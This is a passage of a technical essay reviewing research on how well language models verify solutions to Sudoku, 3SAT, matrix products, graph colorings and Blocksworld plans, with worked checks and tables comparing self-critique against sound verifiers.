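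Song and colleagues suggest, in what they call a post hoc explanation, that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that pretraining had taught most models to check mathematics but not Sudokus. The prompt weakens the second part of this explanation because it gave every model a complete worked check, with a line for each clue and each group. The smaller models failed even with this procedure in front of them, which suggests they had trouble carrying out the steps. As the derivation above shows, false alarms alone would not have reduced the gain to zero, so the smaller models probably overlooked repeats about as often as they passed valid groups, or gave verdicts that didn't follow from their own checks.

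The limit of 512 tokens per output may also have contributed. By a rough count, a check written out like the one in the prompt takes about that many, so some verdicts may have been cut short, though the same limit didn't stop the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model.

### Newer models on harder puzzles

Solving a hard Sudoku requires checking along the way, because the solver has to recognize a dead end before it can back out. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, gave random 9-by-9 puzzles to five models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and none solved any. After one wrong inference the models could not backtrack, and they often ended with contradictory grids. The researchers then trained a small transformer, with 42 million parameters, on written-out searches that included guesses,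 dead ends and backtracking, and it solved 99% of random puzzles.

General-purpose models have since caught up considerably. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with about 56 blanks each. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of 50 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%.

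The three October models failed 67 times. In 31 of those cases, the model hit its token limit or the call ended in a technical error. In another 19, the model returned a grid that broke a row, column or box rule, which a check of the 27 groups would have exposed. These models reason for tens of thousands of tokens, so they had ample room for a final check, but in these 19 cases they either skipped it or did it badly. Davis and colleagues didn't ask the models to grade finished grids, however, so the experiment doesn't measure self-verification directly.

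A sound verifier can catch errors that a model misses. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, using a program that can check any unfinished board and identify the broken rule. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single response and 30.0% when it could work over many turns and have its boards checked. GPT-5.2 improved from 20.2% to 56.0%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time, since the median attempt took 29 turns. Still, Claude Opus 4.6's improvement suggests that it could make good use of error reports that it did not reliably produce for itself.

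A program can create Sudoku puzzles and grade answers without ever solving a puzzle. *RLVE* (2025), which builds training tasks for language models, makes Sudokus by removing numbers from a completed grid and grades answers by checking them against the rules.

### Nine tasks side by side

Lu and colleagues compared Sudoku with eight other tasks. One was 3SAT, a logic problem about variables that can be true or false. A formula consists of three-part clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the solver must choose values that make at least one part of every clause true. 3SAT is NP-complete, which means any problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such problems as "difficult to solve, easy to verify" in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*.

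Lu and colleagues plotted verification accuracy against solving accuracy and found that the tasks fell into two clusters. One held 3SAT, Sudoku and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AIME. The other held matrix multiplication and four sets of questions about science, social science and common sense. Tasks in the first cluster had higher verification accuracy relative to their solving accuracy, and larger verifier gains (precision minus the generator's accuracy). The difference in gains is the stronger evidence, because a verifier can reach high accuracy on a hard task just by rejecting every answer. Gains from self-verification were small on every task, so the clusters differ mostly when models check other models' answers.

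Lu and colleagues explain the result for Sudoku and 3SAT by saying that both take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. Their problems are too small for this difference to matter. Their 3SAT formulas have at most eight variables and eight clauses. Random values satisfy a clause with three different variables seven times in eight, so they would satisfy eight random clauses about a third of the time. In the paper's sample formula, the variable d appears without "not" in all six clauses, so setting d to true satisfies the whole formula.

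These Sudokus are 9-by-9 grids with only 12 blanks, an average of about 1.3 per row. A solver can often fill a blank by listing the eight digits in its row and finding the missing one, which takes about as much work as checking one row, column or box. The solver has 12 blanks to fill, while a full check covers all 27 rows, columns and boxes.

Adding blanks makes a Sudoku much harder to solve but barely harder to check, because a checker always reads the same 27 rows, columns and boxes. Davis and colleagues trained separate copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on puzzles with different numbers of blanks, and had each write the solution without reasoning. Accuracy was 79% with 8 random blanks, 56% with 16 and 9% with 32. It was zero on the natural puzzles, which have about 56 blanks. Hard Sudokus therefore show the asymmetry that complexity theory describes, but Lu and colleagues'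 puzzles are near the easy end of the range, where it disappears.

A more likely explanation for the Sudoku and 3SAT results is that errors in these tasks, such as a repeated digit or a false clause, are easy to see once someone looks in the right place. By contrast, spotting a wrong entry in a matrix product requires doing the arithmetic.

Larger 3SAT formulas would make checking harder too. Unlike a wrong Sudoku grid, a wrong assignment can violate just one clause, so the checker may have only one chance to catch the error. With 75 variables and 300 clauses, a model that wrongly flagged 2% of satisfied clauses would accept only 0.2% of correct assignments.

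Solvers also do poorly at that size. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models, up to GPT-5, more than 2,700 3SAT formulas and asked whether each had a solution. The models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which scores well when most of the formulas are satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only for getting both right. By this measure, the models had very limited ability beyond about 25 variables. The prompt also asked for the value of each variable whenever a model answered "satisfiable", so a model could have checked that answer clause by clause, but an "unsatisfiable" answer came with nothing comparable to check.

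### Does a matrix product have a shortcut?

Checking a matrix product can take less work than computing it by the standard method, so Lu and colleagues are mathematically wrong to say that verifying one offers no shortcut like the one for Sudoku. Each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the results. For two n-by-n matrices, the standard method takes n³ multiplications. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) describes Freivalds' algorithm, which checks a proposed product C in a number of steps proportional to n². The algorithm picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. Computing Br first saves work because the algorithm then only ever multiplies a matrix by a single column.

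Here is a 2-by-2 case in which C has one wrong entry, 13 instead of 12.

```
A = 1  2     B = 2  0     AB =  4   6     C =  4   6
    3  4         1  3          10  12         10  13
```

With r = (1, 1), Br is (2, 4) and A(Br) is (10, 22). But Cr is (10, 23), so the checker rejects C. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (6, 12) and Cr is (6, 13), so the checker rejects C again. With r = (1, 0) both are (4, 10), and with r = (0, 0) both are zero, so C passes each time. The check catches the error for two of the four possible choices of r.

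A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. With the rest of r held fixed, changing its j-th number from 0 to 1 changes the result in that entry's row, so at most one of the two values can make the sides agree there. A wrong product passes ten independent rounds with probability at most 1/1,024, while a correct product always passes. *Maverick* (2026) gives a version that draws the numbers in r from a larger set (a finite field), which lowers the probability of a miss to at most one divided by the size of the set.

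These guarantees hold for every wrong C, whoever produced it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires the same kind of guarantee from a model acting as a checker in its protocol. The limit on accepting false claims must hold whatever strategy the other side uses, and a false positive rate measured on a sample of answers doesn't guarantee this.

Freivalds' check saves less work on small matrices. Lu and colleagues used 4-by-4 matrices, for which the full product takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. One round of the check takes 16 multiplications and at most 36 additions, or 52 operations. Two rounds take up to 104 operations and may still miss an error a quarter of the time, so at this size random checks are hardly better than redoing the product.

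A fixed column of 1s works better against a single wrong entry. It compares row sums, and one wrong entry always changes a row sum, so 52 operations are enough to catch it. It would miss errors that cancel out within a row, which is why r is chosen at random. The saving also depends on the task. As *Maverick* points out, checking the product of a matrix and a single column this way takes about as much work as computing it.

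Freivalds' check only helps a verifier that uses it. Lu and colleagues prompt the model to consider whether the answer is accurate and the reasoning sound, but they don't suggest a particular check. A model that recomputes all 16 entries does as much arithmetic as the solver and can make the same mistakes. Adding Freivalds' check to the prompt would be an easy experiment, though the smaller models in the Sudoku experiment gained nothing from the worked procedure in their prompts.

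## Why did GPT-4 fail to check graph colorings?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Coloring a graph means giving each vertex one of a fixed number of colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to color the graph below with three colors, and it proposed this coloring.

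```
Edges     0–7   0–8   0–9   0–11   1–13   2–9    3–8    3–11   3–12
          4–12  5–11  6–9   7–10   7–13   9–11   10–13  11–13

Color 1   0  1  2  3  4
Color 2   5  6  7  8  12
Color 3   9  10  11  13
```

The checker goes through the list of edges once and compares the two colors at each edge. In this example, 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13 each join two vertices of color 3, so the coloring is wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) writes the check as a short loop, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. The checker must also confirm that every vertex has a color and that the coloring uses no more colors than allowed. The prompt contains everything needed for these steps, so missing knowledge can't explain a failed check.

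Finding a coloring is harder in general than checking one. Fourteen vertices can be given three colors in 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, ways, and coloring with three or more colors is NP-complete. But a wrong coloring can be harder to catch than a wrong Sudoku grid, because it can fail at a single edge. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' colorings often look plausible but contain small faults of this kind.

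When GPT-4 judged its own coloring, it correctly reported a conflict between vertices 9 and 11. It also reported one between vertices 0 and 3, which have the same color but no edge between them, and it missed the other two real conflicts.

### Four tasks, with and without a sound verifier

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues extended this experiment to four tasks with 100 instances each: graph coloring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with obfuscated names. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach 24. For example, the solver can combine 1, 1, 4 and 6 as 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.

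In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the loop ended. If not, it got a new prompt with all its earlier attempts and criticisms and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a sound verifier judged the answers, and the feedback to GPT-4 was only whether each was right. For plain resampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, and the sound verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one.

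| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier | Resampling with a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

When GPT-4 critiqued its own answers, accuracy fell on every task except Blocksworld. A sound verifier raised accuracy on all four tasks, mostly by recognizing a correct answer when one appeared. Resampling GPT-4 without giving it feedback worked about as well as the feedback loop on most tasks. Resampling lagged on the Game of 24, but 25 samples brought accuracy there to 42%. A majority vote over 15 answers scored only 14% on graph coloring.

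Stechly and colleagues also tried more detailed feedback and report that it made very little difference. That is true of graph coloring, where accuracy was 37% when the feedback named the first conflict and 34% when it named every conflict. But on Blocksworld, naming the first mistake raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, far above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 samples. Feedback can evidently help when the solver is able to use it.

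The set-up probably lowered some of these figures. The prompts for graph coloring and the Game of 24 told GPT-4 to write its answer first, or to write nothing else, so it had to solve the problems without a chain of thought. The verifier could also reject a correct answer because of the text around it. In a published Game of 24 example, GPT-4 answered (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, which uses the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6 and equals 24. The verifier rejected this as malformed, apparently because GPT-4 had written an explanation before it.

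Self-critique looks better in a newer experiment with written reasoning, but it still did no better than voting. In *CORE* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of 200 Game of 24 puzzles in one attempt. It solved 75% when it criticized and revised its own answers, 78% with a majority vote over eight answers, and 92% with a search guided by a verifier.

### What GPT-4's verdicts were worth

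Stechly and colleagues measured the verdicts separately by giving GPT-4 a fixed set of answers to judge. For each of the 100 graphs, it judged a correct coloring, the same coloring with one vertex changed to match a neighbor, a coloring with too many colors, a random coloring, and one it had written itself. The sets for the other tasks had a similar mix.

| Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Verification accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
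|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The accuracy for Blocksworld follows from the error counts in its row. The paper gives 71.8%, which doesn't match those counts.

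GPT-4 accepted 30 colorings, of which only 5 were correct, so it would have scored higher by rejecting everything. The prompt may explain some of the 25 wrong acceptances, because it stated the optimal number of colors but didn't say that exceeding it was a mistake. Of the 382 wrong colorings, 100 had no conflicts and were wrong only because they used too many colors. This omission in the prompt doesn't explain why GPT-4 rejected 113 correct colorings.

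GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colorings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so keeping only the colorings it accepted would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 0.65. The share that are correct would fall from 16% to about 11%. GPT-4 accepted only five correct colorings, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that its acceptance carried useful information.

The forecasts for the other tasks are much better. On the Game of 24, filtering would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 7.6, raising accuracy from 5% to about 29%. Accuracy would rise from 40% to 75% on Blocksworld and from 4% to 19% on Mystery Blocksworld, though the 19% is based on only five accepted plans.

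### Why the loops did worse than the forecasts

All four loops fell short of these forecasts, partly because the researchers had constructed most of the test answers, and GPT-4 was worse at spotting its own mistakes than constructed ones. GPT-4 had written only 100 of the 4,100 Game of 24 expressions, and it misjudged 29 of those 100. The published counts imply that at least 25 of the 29 were wrong expressions that it accepted, which means it accepted at least 26% of its own wrong expressions, compared with 10% of all wrong expressions in the test. Using a false positive rate of 26% lowers the Game of 24 forecast from 29% to about 14%.

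Even 14% may be too high, because the calculation treats all puzzles as equally hard. Only 28% of the puzzles had a correct expression among their fifteen samples, so even a perfect verifier choosing among those samples could not have reached 29%.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 53 of its 55 correct plans and 17 of its 45 wrong ones. Using those rates lowers the forecast from 75% to 63%, which is fairly close to the loop's 55%.

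In the 2023 experiment of Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, GPT-4 accepted a coloring in only 4 of 100 loops, and all four were wrong. The other 96 loops ran to the end and returned the last attempt, which was correct in only one of them. The rejections alone don't explain this result, because accuracy would have stayed near 16% if last attempts had been as good as first attempts. GPT-4's attempts also got worse, falling from 16% correct to about 1%.

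In 40 of those 100 loops, GPT-4 wrote a correct coloring at some point. In 39 of them, it then reported conflicts that did not exist, and the loop moved on to a wrong coloring. In the remaining loop, the correct coloring came after the last criticism, so it was kept. Each new prompt contained all the earlier colorings and GPT-4's largely false criticisms of them. If GPT-4 followed the criticism, it would change colorings that were already correct.

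Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati told GPT-4 that a randomly chosen valid edge was in conflict. They report that it "fixed" 94% of these edges, the same share as when they named a real conflict. This figure may overstate how readily GPT-4 followed the feedback, because the ends of a valid edge already have different colors and the paper doesn't make clear whether an edge GPT-4 left alone counted as fixed. The paper also doesn't establish whether bad feedback made later colorings worse or whether GPT-4's correct answers tend to come early.

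### Edges that were not in the graph

GPT-4's most common error was inventing edges. Of its critiques of the 100 correct colorings, 72 contained an invented edge, 29 gave a vertex the wrong color, and some did both. Typically, GPT-4 picked two vertices that shared a color and falsely claimed that an edge joined them.

The prompt may have encouraged this by asking GPT-4 to point out which vertices of the same color share an edge. That wording suggests starting with pairs of same-colored vertices and looking for each pair in the edge list. Any 3-coloring of 14 vertices has at least 26 such pairs, and in a correct coloring none of them is in the list. Checking the colors of each edge's two vertices instead takes only 17 comparisons for the graph above, and doesn't require deciding whether an edge exists.

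A verifier that wrongly flags a modest share of valid edges can reject almost every correct coloring. By the formula from the Sudoku discussion, it accepts a correct coloring with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the false alarm rate per edge and n is the number of edges. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colorings in the 2023 experiment, where the graphs had 24 edges on average. A false alarm rate of about 12% would be enough to produce that result. To accept half of the correct colorings with 24 edges, the verifier would need a rate below 3%.

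*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) proves a similar result for searches that abandon a partial answer when a verifier judges it a dead end. The tolerable rate of false alarms, in which the verifier rejects a partial answer that could still lead to a solution, is inversely proportional to the number of verdicts. If the verifier misses a dead end, an exhaustive search takes longer but can still find the solution.

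The formula is only an illustration here, because GPT-4 did not write out a check of each edge. It also explains only the false alarms, which on their own would leave most of the accepted answers correct, as with Sudoku. GPT-4 accepted wrong colorings at least as often as correct ones, so it must also have missed real conflicts. According to Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, it rejected a coloring for a reason that matched the graph in only about a quarter of cases, and only when it named at most one edge.

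### Was it retrieval or a badly executed check?

Stechly and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 works more by approximate retrieval than by reasoning. A comparison of Blocksworld with its obfuscated version offers some support. Obfuscating the names left the steps unchanged, but GPT-4's solving accuracy fell from 40% to 4%, and the share of correct plans it rejected rose from 15% to 97%.

The Game of 24 results suggest instead that GPT-4 executed the check poorly. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step before its verdict, verification accuracy rose from 87.0% to 98.8%. The self-critique loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%, 6 points below that of the loop in which a sound verifier gave detailed feedback. The model and the expressions were the same, so GPT-4 could do the check when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step prompt used 17 times as many output tokens.

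Chain of thought helped less on graph coloring, where GPT-4 still rejected 71 of 118 correct colorings (60%) and accepted 41 of 382 wrong ones. These verdicts are still informative, since keeping only the colorings it accepted would raise accuracy from 16% to about 41%. But the loop with this verifier scored 0%.

These two results are hard to reconcile. GPT-4's first answer was correct on about 16 of the 100 graphs. If it rejected 60% of correct colorings, it should have accepted about six of these in the first round, and the chance of rejecting all 16 would be about 0.03%. Either GPT-4 rejected its own correct colorings much more often than the constructed ones, or something else went wrong in the loop.

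The retrieval view can also fit the Game of 24 results, since worked arithmetic is probably far more common in training data than worked checks of edge lists. Retrieval and poor execution overlap as explanations, because a model that has seen few examples of a procedure may carry it out badly. Still, poor execution seems to describe the graph coloring failures better, because GPT-4 misread a list in its prompt, and writing out its reasoning reduced the share of correct colorings it rejected from 96% to 60%.

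A prompt that made GPT-4 copy out each edge with its two colors would have tested this more directly. The chain-of-thought prompt left the procedure up to the model. In one response that Stechly and colleagues print, GPT-4 came close to such a check. It went through 24 edges, grouped by vertex, compared the colors on each, and accepted the coloring, though it contradicted itself about one edge near the end.

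### Reasoning models

A limited search found no published test of whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can check finished colorings. Benchmarks that include graph coloring, such as that of Yang and colleagues, use programs to grade the answers. The closest evidence is that reasoning models solve coloring problems far better than GPT-4 did. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-mini solved 96% of 220 coloring problems released with the GPT-4 study, but only 50% of another set. *NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 gave valid answers to 97% of a group of graph problems that included coloring, compared with 65% for GPT-4o.

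Reasoning models still invented edges, however. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave reasoning models 500 graphs with eight vertices and asked for a coloring with four colors, if one existed. For almost all the models, most errors were claims that a colorable graph could not be colored. DeepSeek-R1 made this error 39 times on problems worded as mathematics, and in 33 of those cases its answer would have been right if the edges it invented had existed. The same was true of only 17 of 143 such errors by Grok 3 Mini at low reasoning effort, so invented edges were not the only cause.

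To test whether the invented edges caused the errors, Heyman and Zylberberg built colorable graphs that would become impossible to color if an edge were added between the two highest-numbered vertices. The models invented this edge most often. Error rates rose for almost every model. The best models rarely failed on the original graphs, and o3-mini at high effort made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the mathematically worded problems. Heyman and Zylberberg also saw many responses in which a model corrected an invented edge before answering, which GPT-4 had little room to do in its short verdicts.

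## Can a model check its own plans?

A plan is a list of actions that should lead from a starting state to a goal. To check one, a verifier follows the actions in order and records what is true after each. Blocksworld has four actions, and a block counts as clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; X is no longer on the table |
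| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

Suppose block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C. Here is a check of a six-action plan.

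```
Action                Preconditions    State afterwards
(start)                                C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear
1 unstack C from A    met              A, B on table and clear; holding C
2 put down C          met              A, B, C on table and clear
3 pick up A           met              B, C on table and clear; holding A
4 stack A on B        met              A on B; B, C on table; A, C clear
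5 pick up B           B is not clear   (plan rejected)
6 stack B on C
```

If every action had passed, the checker would have compared the last state with the goal. The plan fails because it stacks A on B too early. Stacking B on C first gives a valid plan, also with six actions.

The prompt contains all the rules, so the difficulty is keeping track of which facts are true after each step. Checking the valid plan takes 14 precondition tests and 27 changes to individual facts, and each test depends on the changes before it. In a Sudoku grid, by contrast, each row, column and box can be checked separately.

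A single error in tracking the facts can make the checker reach the wrong conclusion. If it failed to cross out "B is clear" after step 4, steps 5 and 6 would pass. The final record would contain both "A on B" and "B on C", so the checker would accept a plan that nobody can carry out. If it instead failed to record at step 1 that A had become clear, it would reject the valid plan.

### GPT-4 as a plan checker in 2023

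In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems with a self-critique loop like the one Stechly and colleagues later used. Accuracy rose by the same amount, from 40% to 55%. With VAL, a standard program for validating plans, as the verifier, accuracy reached 88%. Valmeekam and colleagues note that even the rise to 55% might come from the extra attempts rather than from GPT-4's verdicts.

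They blame false acceptances for most of the shortfall. Of the 45 loops that ended with a wrong plan, 38 ended because GPT-4 had accepted it, and they report this as a false positive rate of 84%. That figure is misleading because the loop stops at the first plan GPT-4 accepts, so it has accepted nearly all final plans. The loops averaged 3.48 plans each, so GPT-4 judged about 348 plans, of which it accepted 92. If nearly all of the other 256 were wrong, GPT-4 accepted only about 13% of the wrong plans it judged. Stechly and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 19% on a fixed set of plans.

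Mistaken acceptances at that rate still let many wrong plans through in a loop, because the loop ends as soon as the model accepts one. Of the 92 accepted plans, 41% were wrong.

Valmeekam and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with the rules, the problem and the plan to be checked, but gave it no worked example or procedure for the check. They left chain-of-thought prompting to future work.

### A loop with a written procedure

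*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports much better results from a similar loop. It uses models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model writes each plan after seeing 16 solved examples, then judges and revises it as GPT-4 did, for up to ten rounds. VAL grades only the last plan.

The main difference is in the verification prompt, which includes the formal definition of the domain. For each action, the prompt tells the model to take the preconditions from the definition, verify that they are met, then apply the action and write out the resulting state. It also forbids skipping steps. In a variant with voting, the model checks each plan five times and the majority verdict is final.

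The table compares this loop with one in which VAL supplies the feedback. The last column shows the improvement from self-critique as a share of the improvement with VAL. Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot must navigate rooms using keys.

| Problems | First plan | Self-critique | With VAL | Share of VAL's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
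| The same, with voting | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

The gains on the hard sets are smaller for two reasons. Even with VAL, the model solved only 38.8% of the hard Logistics problems, because it often failed to write a valid plan in any of its attempts, which no verifier can fix. Self-critique also captured a smaller share of the available improvement on the harder sets. On hard Mini-Grid, it added 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

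The most surprising results are for Mystery Blocksworld, which obfuscates the names. GPT-4 had rejected 97% of correct plans there. Gemini still wrote far fewer valid plans with the obfuscated names, but its self-critique loop did nearly as well as the loop with VAL, and with voting the two were about equal (37.8% and 37.3%). The unfamiliar words seem to have hurt Gemini's ability to write plans much more than its ability to check them. That would be hard to explain if the verifier relied only on similar text from its training data.

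Bohnet and colleagues reached the headline figure of 89.3% with some outside help. For Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, they included eight worked checks in the verification prompt and made sure the verdicts in those checks agreed with a validator. They used no worked checks for Logistics or Mini-Grid.

### Which instructions mattered?

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the verification prompt, one after another, on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. The last column is calculated from the total number of model calls, with two calls per round.

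| Verification prompt | First plan | After ten rounds | Plans per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, no worked checks | 55.7% | 79.5% | 3.1 |
| No domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% | 2.9 |
| Also no three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 2.1 |
| Only told to verify by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% | 1.7 |

With the shortest prompt, the loop gave essentially no benefit. The model could still reason at length before its verdict, but the prompt didn't require it to go through every action. It also accepted plans sooner, after 1.7 attempts on average instead of 3.1. Accuracy also fell, so the model was most likely accepting more wrong plans.

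The full procedure improved accuracy more than the examples did. Adding eight worked checks to the full instructions raised accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.7%. Repeating the check helped more than adding examples, and accuracy reached 84.5% with two votes and 84.6% with five. With two votes, a tie counted as a rejection, so a plan had to pass both checks.

The ablation partly separates missing knowledge from poor execution. Removing the definition took away the rules and lowered the score by 5 points. Removing the procedure took away guidance but no information, and lowered the score by another 10. Poor execution therefore looks like the bigger problem, at least in Blocksworld, which appears in textbooks so often that Gemini could probably recall the rules. In an unfamiliar domain, a checker without the definition would have to guess the rules.

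Because the cuts are cumulative, the table has no row for a prompt that includes the rules but not the procedure, which is the prompt GPT-4 had in 2023.

### Does this explain GPT-4's failure?

Bohnet and colleagues give a better comparison in an appendix, where they ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with Stechly and colleagues' older prompts. The Blocksworld problems had 3 to 5 blocks, and the planning prompt included one solved example.

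| Format of the problem | Verdict | First plan | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Short | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Plain English | Chain of thought | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| Formal notation | Short | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| Formal notation | Chain of thought | 39.2% | 65.0% |

On the same problems, Gemini gained 36 points with the new prompts but at most 7 from short verdicts. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers asked for the check, so it does not show that language models of that period were unable to check plans.

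The results do not show that GPT-4 would have succeeded with the new prompt, because Bohnet and colleagues did not run the 2023 model and the effect varied among the models they did run. On Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve. Their planning prompt also differed from the earlier one, with 16 solved examples instead of one and formal notation instead of English. It's also unclear how much of each gain comes from the verdicts and how much from the criticism, since a more careful check gives the generator a better description of its mistake.

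The two sets of results also differ on how much chain of thought helped. It added 26 points with the older prompts in formal notation and about 1 point in the ablation. One likely reason is that the older prompts described the rules, while the shortest prompt in the ablation did not.

### Wrong plans that pass

False acceptances remained the most common error even with the full procedure, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with graph colorings, rejecting almost all of them. False acceptances hurt a loop more on hard problems, because more of the plans it checks are wrong. This probably explains some of the smaller shares on the hard sets, although mistakes in longer plans may also be harder to spot.

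Bohnet and colleagues print Gemini's complete check of an eight-action plan for five blocks, and its record of the blocks contains errors. After the sixth action, Gemini lists block b3 as both clear and not clear. Before the end, it also drops the fact that b2 is on b5, which is part of the goal, but its conclusion still lists that fact as true. The plan is valid, so the verdict is right, but the conclusion did not come from the written record. Checking plans this way would lead Gemini to accept some invalid ones.

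### Newer evidence

*ProRAC* (2025) tests whether a model does better if it updates the state one action at a time. Its questions come from *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark that separates single-step questions, such as whether an action is possible, from multi-step ones, such as whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan. *ProRAC* reports that on multiple-choice questions across six domains, GPT-4o averaged 93% on working out the state after an action but only 57% on validating plans. Accumulating errors could produce a difference of that size. If each update independently has a 93% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 48%.

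The step-by-step method raised GPT-4o's validation score from 40% to 90% in one domain and from 40% to 80% in another, but lowered it from 90% to 30% in a third. All the scores are multiples of ten, so each is probably based on very few questions. They still suggest that a procedure that works in Blocksworld may not work in every domain.

GPT-5 makes almost no errors when judging plans of this kind. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on a simplified set of verification problems from the benchmark PlanBench. GPT-5 judged 99.6% of the plans correctly at its low reasoning setting, and GPT-4o judged 80.4% correctly. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o accepted only about 3% of the wrong plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones, so not every model and prompt errs mainly by accepting wrong plans. The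 plans came from the benchmark, and models may find their own plans harder to judge.

Ramani and colleagues also had the language models translate each plan into a formal description of states and transitions. A model checker, a program that tests whether such a system has a stated property, then determined whether the plan achieved its goal. This method was less accurate than asking the language models directly.

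| Model | Direct verdict | Translation | Translations the checker could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 6.9% |

The accuracy figures for translation leave out the unreadable cases. If those counted as errors, GPT-5 would score 89% and GPT-4o 34%. The model checker's proof is sound, but it applies only to the translation. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. VAL avoids this problem when the plan and the rules are already in formal notation.

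Open models have improved as well. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on a harder version of ACPBench, in which the model must write the answer instead of choosing it. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on plan validation with chain of thought. Scores generally rose with model size and longer reasoning on questions that involve following actions and updating states.

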